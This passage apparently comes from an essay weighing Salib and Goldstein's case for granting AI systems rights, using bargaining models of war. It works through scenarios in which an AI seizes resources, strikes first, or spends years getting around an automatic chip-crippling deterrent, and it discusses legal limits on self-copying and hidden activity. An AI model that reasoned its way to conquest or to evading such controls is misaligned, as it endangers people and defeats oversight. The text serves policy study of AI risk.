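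They reply that a very capable AI might build fusion reactors and then be short of chips, not energy. That could happen, but an AI short of chips would want more factories, which need land, materials and power, so it could soon be competing with people again. People would be much safer if chips depended on an ingredient that stayed scarce and nobody needed to live.

### Taking instead of trading

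Salib and Goldstein use Fearon's bargaining argument to answer the objection that an AI might gain more by seizing everything people own, even if human work is worth paying for. They argue that because war destroys resources, some division would leave both sides better off than fighting.

That comfort shrinks as the AI becomes more powerful. If it had a 95 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 5 per cent of resources, it could expect about 90 per cent by fighting, so humans could keep at most a little under 10 per cent. That might still be plenty to live on in an economy that AI had made vastly richer. But the human share falls towards nothing as the AI's victory becomes more certain and war becomes less destructive.

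The other answer is to make conquest less valuable. Salib and Goldstein suggest an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI seized power. People could still use ordinary computers, but the AI would lose what was most valuable to it. Suppose a working system would cut the value of a successful attack from 5,000 to 1,000. If the system had more than a 50% chance of working, the AI would prefer to ignore peaceful humans even without any trade. An imperfect off switch could help in the same way.

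Such a system would be a kind of second-strike capability, with similar dangers. A false alarm could destroy a valuable industry and start the war the system was meant to prevent. The AI might also spend years finding a way around the system, or see it as a sign that humans were preparing to attack. The system would protect people best if the AI could not disable it or mistake its purpose.

### If one side expects to become dominant

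Trade may also collapse now if either side expects the other to need it less later. Suppose humans expect the AI to destroy them after 1,000 more trades, once it can do so safely. Peace is then worth 3,000 points to humans, while attacking a peaceful AI now is worth 5,000. The AI can make the same calculation, so it has to prepare for an attack even if it had no plans to attack humans.

Salib and Goldstein argue that their proposal avoids this problem because trade makes both sides richer, whereas a right not to be harmed only moves value between them. But in Powell's models, peace always preserves some value that war would destroy, and the declining side still attacks if the shift in power is larger than that value. Trade makes peace worth more, so it can prevent a war over a moderate shift, but a sudden and decisive shift could still lead to war.

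Their other answer is to slow the shift. They would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. The law could also forbid an AI to buy weapons or political influence, and require it to record how it uses its computing power. Penalties would depend on how much closer a violation brought the AI to being uncontrollable, even if the AI had not yet harmed anyone. Fines could deter an AI that had property and contracts to lose, but not one that expected to die anyway.

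Legal penalties should work best while an AI is still far from dominance, which is when they are least needed. As an AI approached dominance, it would have less reason to fear a fine, because achieving dominance could be worth more to it than everything a court could take. The rules therefore have to be enforced early, and somebody has to be able to tell when an AI is breaking them.

### Could the rights hasten that day?

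Salib and Goldstein take seriously the possibility that the rights could make the danger worse by giving an AI the money to become dominant. They say this would happen only if an AI of moderate power used the rights to become so strong that it no longer feared war or needed trade. In their model, war starts almost at once without the rights, so the rights can only delay or prevent it. Delay could still be disastrous, because people might have won the early war and would lose the later one.

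Whether granting AI systems rights is worth the risk depends heavily on how likely an early war is without them. Suppose that war is certain without rights, and that humans have an even chance of winning it. If granting rights leads to either lasting peace or defeat, humans should grant them as long as the chance of defeat is below 50 per cent. But if the chance of war without rights is only 40 per cent, humans have an 80 per cent chance of staying safe without granting them, and should do so only if the chance of defeat is below 20 per cent. The case for rights is therefore strongest for people who accept the bleak first table, and much weaker for those who think humans and AI might leave each other alone anyway.

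Salib and Goldstein would rather grant the rights too early than too late, ideally as soon as AI systems can use them sensibly and before the systems are dangerous. Humans could then show that they meant to cooperate before the AI had to decide what to do. They would also give up profits they could have taken from a weak AI by force, which makes the gesture more convincing than a promise, as in Kydd's model of reassurance.

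They think that if the rights turned out to be a mistake, people would probably unite to remove them after an AI had done something frightening. That reassures humans, but an AI that knew people would cancel its rights in a panic would have to worry about how every other AI behaved. One terrible accident could give even a peaceful system a reason to strike first.
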